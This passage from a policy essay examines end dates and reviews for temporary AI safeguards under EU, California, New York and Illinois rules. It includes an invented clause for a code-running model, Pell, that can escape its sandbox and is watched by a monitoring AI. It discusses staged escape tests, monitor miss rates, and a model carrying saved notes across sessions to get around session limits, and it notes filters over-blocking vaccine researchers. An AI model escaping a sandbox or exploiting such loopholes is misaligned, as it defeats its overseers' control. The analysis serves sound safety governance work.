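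A developer therefore needs both, and the EU code combines them by requiring an assessment at 12 months or after a qualifying event, whichever comes first. The main drawback is that a full review after every small update would occupy the safety staff all year. The code sensibly has companies run quick tests, which may be automated, at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or an expansion to a wider group of users, and carry out a fuller assessment if the results are bad.

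### A specimen clause

An invented developer, Ostrey, sells a model called Pell that writes and runs code for customers. In January, testers find that Pell can get out of its sandbox and reach the internet. A new sandbox will take until mid-April. In the meantime, Ostrey wants to use a second AI model to monitor each session and stop it if Pell tries to reach an address that isn't on an approved list. The approver drafts these terms:

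> 1. From 1 February, Ostrey may let customers use Pell to run code without the new sandbox. The monitor must watch every session. No session may last more than two hours, and no more than 50 customers may have access.
> 2. This permission ends on 30 April. The board's risk committee may renew it once, until 31 May at the latest, if an outside evaluator confirms in writing that the new sandbox is built and ready for testing. Without a written renewal, Ostrey switches code-running off on 30 April.
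> 3. Ostrey switches code-running off within an hour if the monitor stops working, if Pell reaches an unapproved address, or if the monitor misses more than 5 of the 100 escape attempts that the evaluator stages each week. It stays off until the evaluator has tested the repair.
> 4. The permission covers the current version of Pell. A retrained version or a new model needs a new permission, but the dates in clause 2 still apply.
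> 5. The monitor stays on whenever customers can run code, until the new sandbox has passed the evaluator's test and worked for 30 days.

The 30 April date leaves about two weeks for delays and keeps the whole period under three months. The limit of five misses is a compromise between catching bad monitors and passing good ones. A monitor that misses one attempt in 10 on average has about a 6 per cent chance of passing in any week, so it will almost certainly fail within a fortnight. A good monitor that misses one in 50 will pass about 98 per cent of the time, but over 13 weeks it has nearly a one in five chance of failing at least once by bad luck. Ostrey would then lose business even though its monitor was good. The evaluator also has to keep inventing new kinds of escape, because otherwise Ostrey could tune the monitor to catch the 100 it has already seen.

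A product manager could still get around the first clause. Pell could save its notes at the end of a two-hour session and read them at the start of the next, and so work on the same task for a week. One of the 50 customers could be a reseller with a million users. The approver adds:

> Two sessions count as one if Pell can use anything saved from the earlier one. Customers may not pass their access to anyone else.

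Ostrey could break the clause without consequences if it were only an internal memo. But if Ostrey's revenue is high enough for SB 53 to apply, it could put the clause in the framework it has to publish in California, and breaking it could then bring a penalty. Ostrey could still amend the clause on 29 April, but it would have to publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. This check is weak because the extra month would be nearly over by the time anybody read the reasons. Ostrey could strengthen it by promising in the framework to publish any change to an end date before the change takes effect.

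### Objections

One objection is that expiry would push users towards less guarded models. If Ostrey switches off code-running on 30 April, some customers will move to a rival that has no monitor. Suppose Pell with its monitor causes one serious incident in 100,000 sessions, and the rival causes ten. If more than a tenth of sessions move to the rival, the switch-off causes more incidents than it prevents.

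This is the AI version of the argument that shutting down a reactor can be riskier than running it, and it should be treated the same way. Ostrey should make the comparison in January, using evidence about what its customers would do, because in late April it will have a strong incentive to conclude that they would all leave. Many customers would probably wait a few weeks for the new sandbox, or use Pell to write code that they run themselves. The objection is stronger when the shutdown is long, or when several rivals offer the same function with fewer safeguards. A law that set the same limits for every developer would remove much of the problem, but not for models that anyone can download and run without the developer's controls.

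Others may expect the reviews to become formalities. This could easily happen to the yearly reviews in California and New York, because a developer only has to review its framework and update it "as appropriate". Outside auditors help, but under the Illinois law the developer hires its own auditor, who may want to be hired again. The rules on conflicts of interest reduce this risk but don't remove it. The better protection is a review that can produce an embarrassing failure rate. If an evaluator stages 100 escapes and reports 12 misses, the committee has little room to interpret the result.

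Regulators could also examine each review closely, because there are so few developers. If 15 companies each had 10 temporary safeguards and reviewed them quarterly, there would be 600 reviews a year. At two working days each, half a dozen officials could read them all. The EU code's drafters endorsed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, so the number of reviews is unlikely to be the obstacle. It may be harder to find officials who can judge whether a test was good.

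The third objection is that an end date could remove a useful filter, just as the lapse of the US chemical security programme removed useful checks. The specimen clause avoids this by ending the permission to run code and keeping the monitor. But some temporary AI safeguards, such as Anthropic's precautionary ASL-3 filters, have no matching permission to end. An end date would be a mistake for them, because the filters would disappear if nobody tested the model in time.

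Leaving such a filter in place indefinitely also has a drawback, because a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will block some from people developing vaccines. The EU code encourages developers to reduce biological risks without unduly limiting medical uses. For a purely precautionary filter, the developer should set a review date and state publicly what test result would justify relaxing it. If the review is late, the filter stays in place, but researchers whose questions it blocks can point to the published criterion and ask why nobody has run the test.
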